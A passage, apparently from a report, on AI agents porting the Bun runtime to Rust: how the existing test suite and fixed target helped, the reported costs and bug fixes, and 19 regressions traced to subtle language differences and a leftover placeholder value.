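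The existing tests made this much easier. They check Bun from the outside and are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. On one platform, the suite has more than 60,000 tests and almost 1.4 million individual checks. Agents in SlopCodeBench, by contrast, can't see the benchmark's test suite and have to infer from their own code what earlier specifications required.

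The target was also fixed. The agents could settle any question about what the new program should do by consulting the old one, whose architecture already reflected years of human decisions. They translated that architecture file by file with as few changes as possible, so they never had to design for unknown future requirements. The port is strong evidence that agents can work successfully on a large codebase, but it gives little indication of how well they would have kept Bun consistent while its requirements were changing.

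Most of the evidence for its success comes from Sumner himself, although Willison (2026) independently found 563 Rust filenames inside the released Claude Code program, which runs on Bun. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and uses less memory. He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 before the merge, at Anthropic's public prices, and would have taken three engineers about a year.

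The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, that the tests had not caught before the merge. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent put a line that updated a list inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the update happened only during development. Another regression came from a temporary value left in the code. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, where the original used 2,048, and real projects hit the lower limit. The number had a comment beside it with a plan to set the proper value in a later phase of the port.
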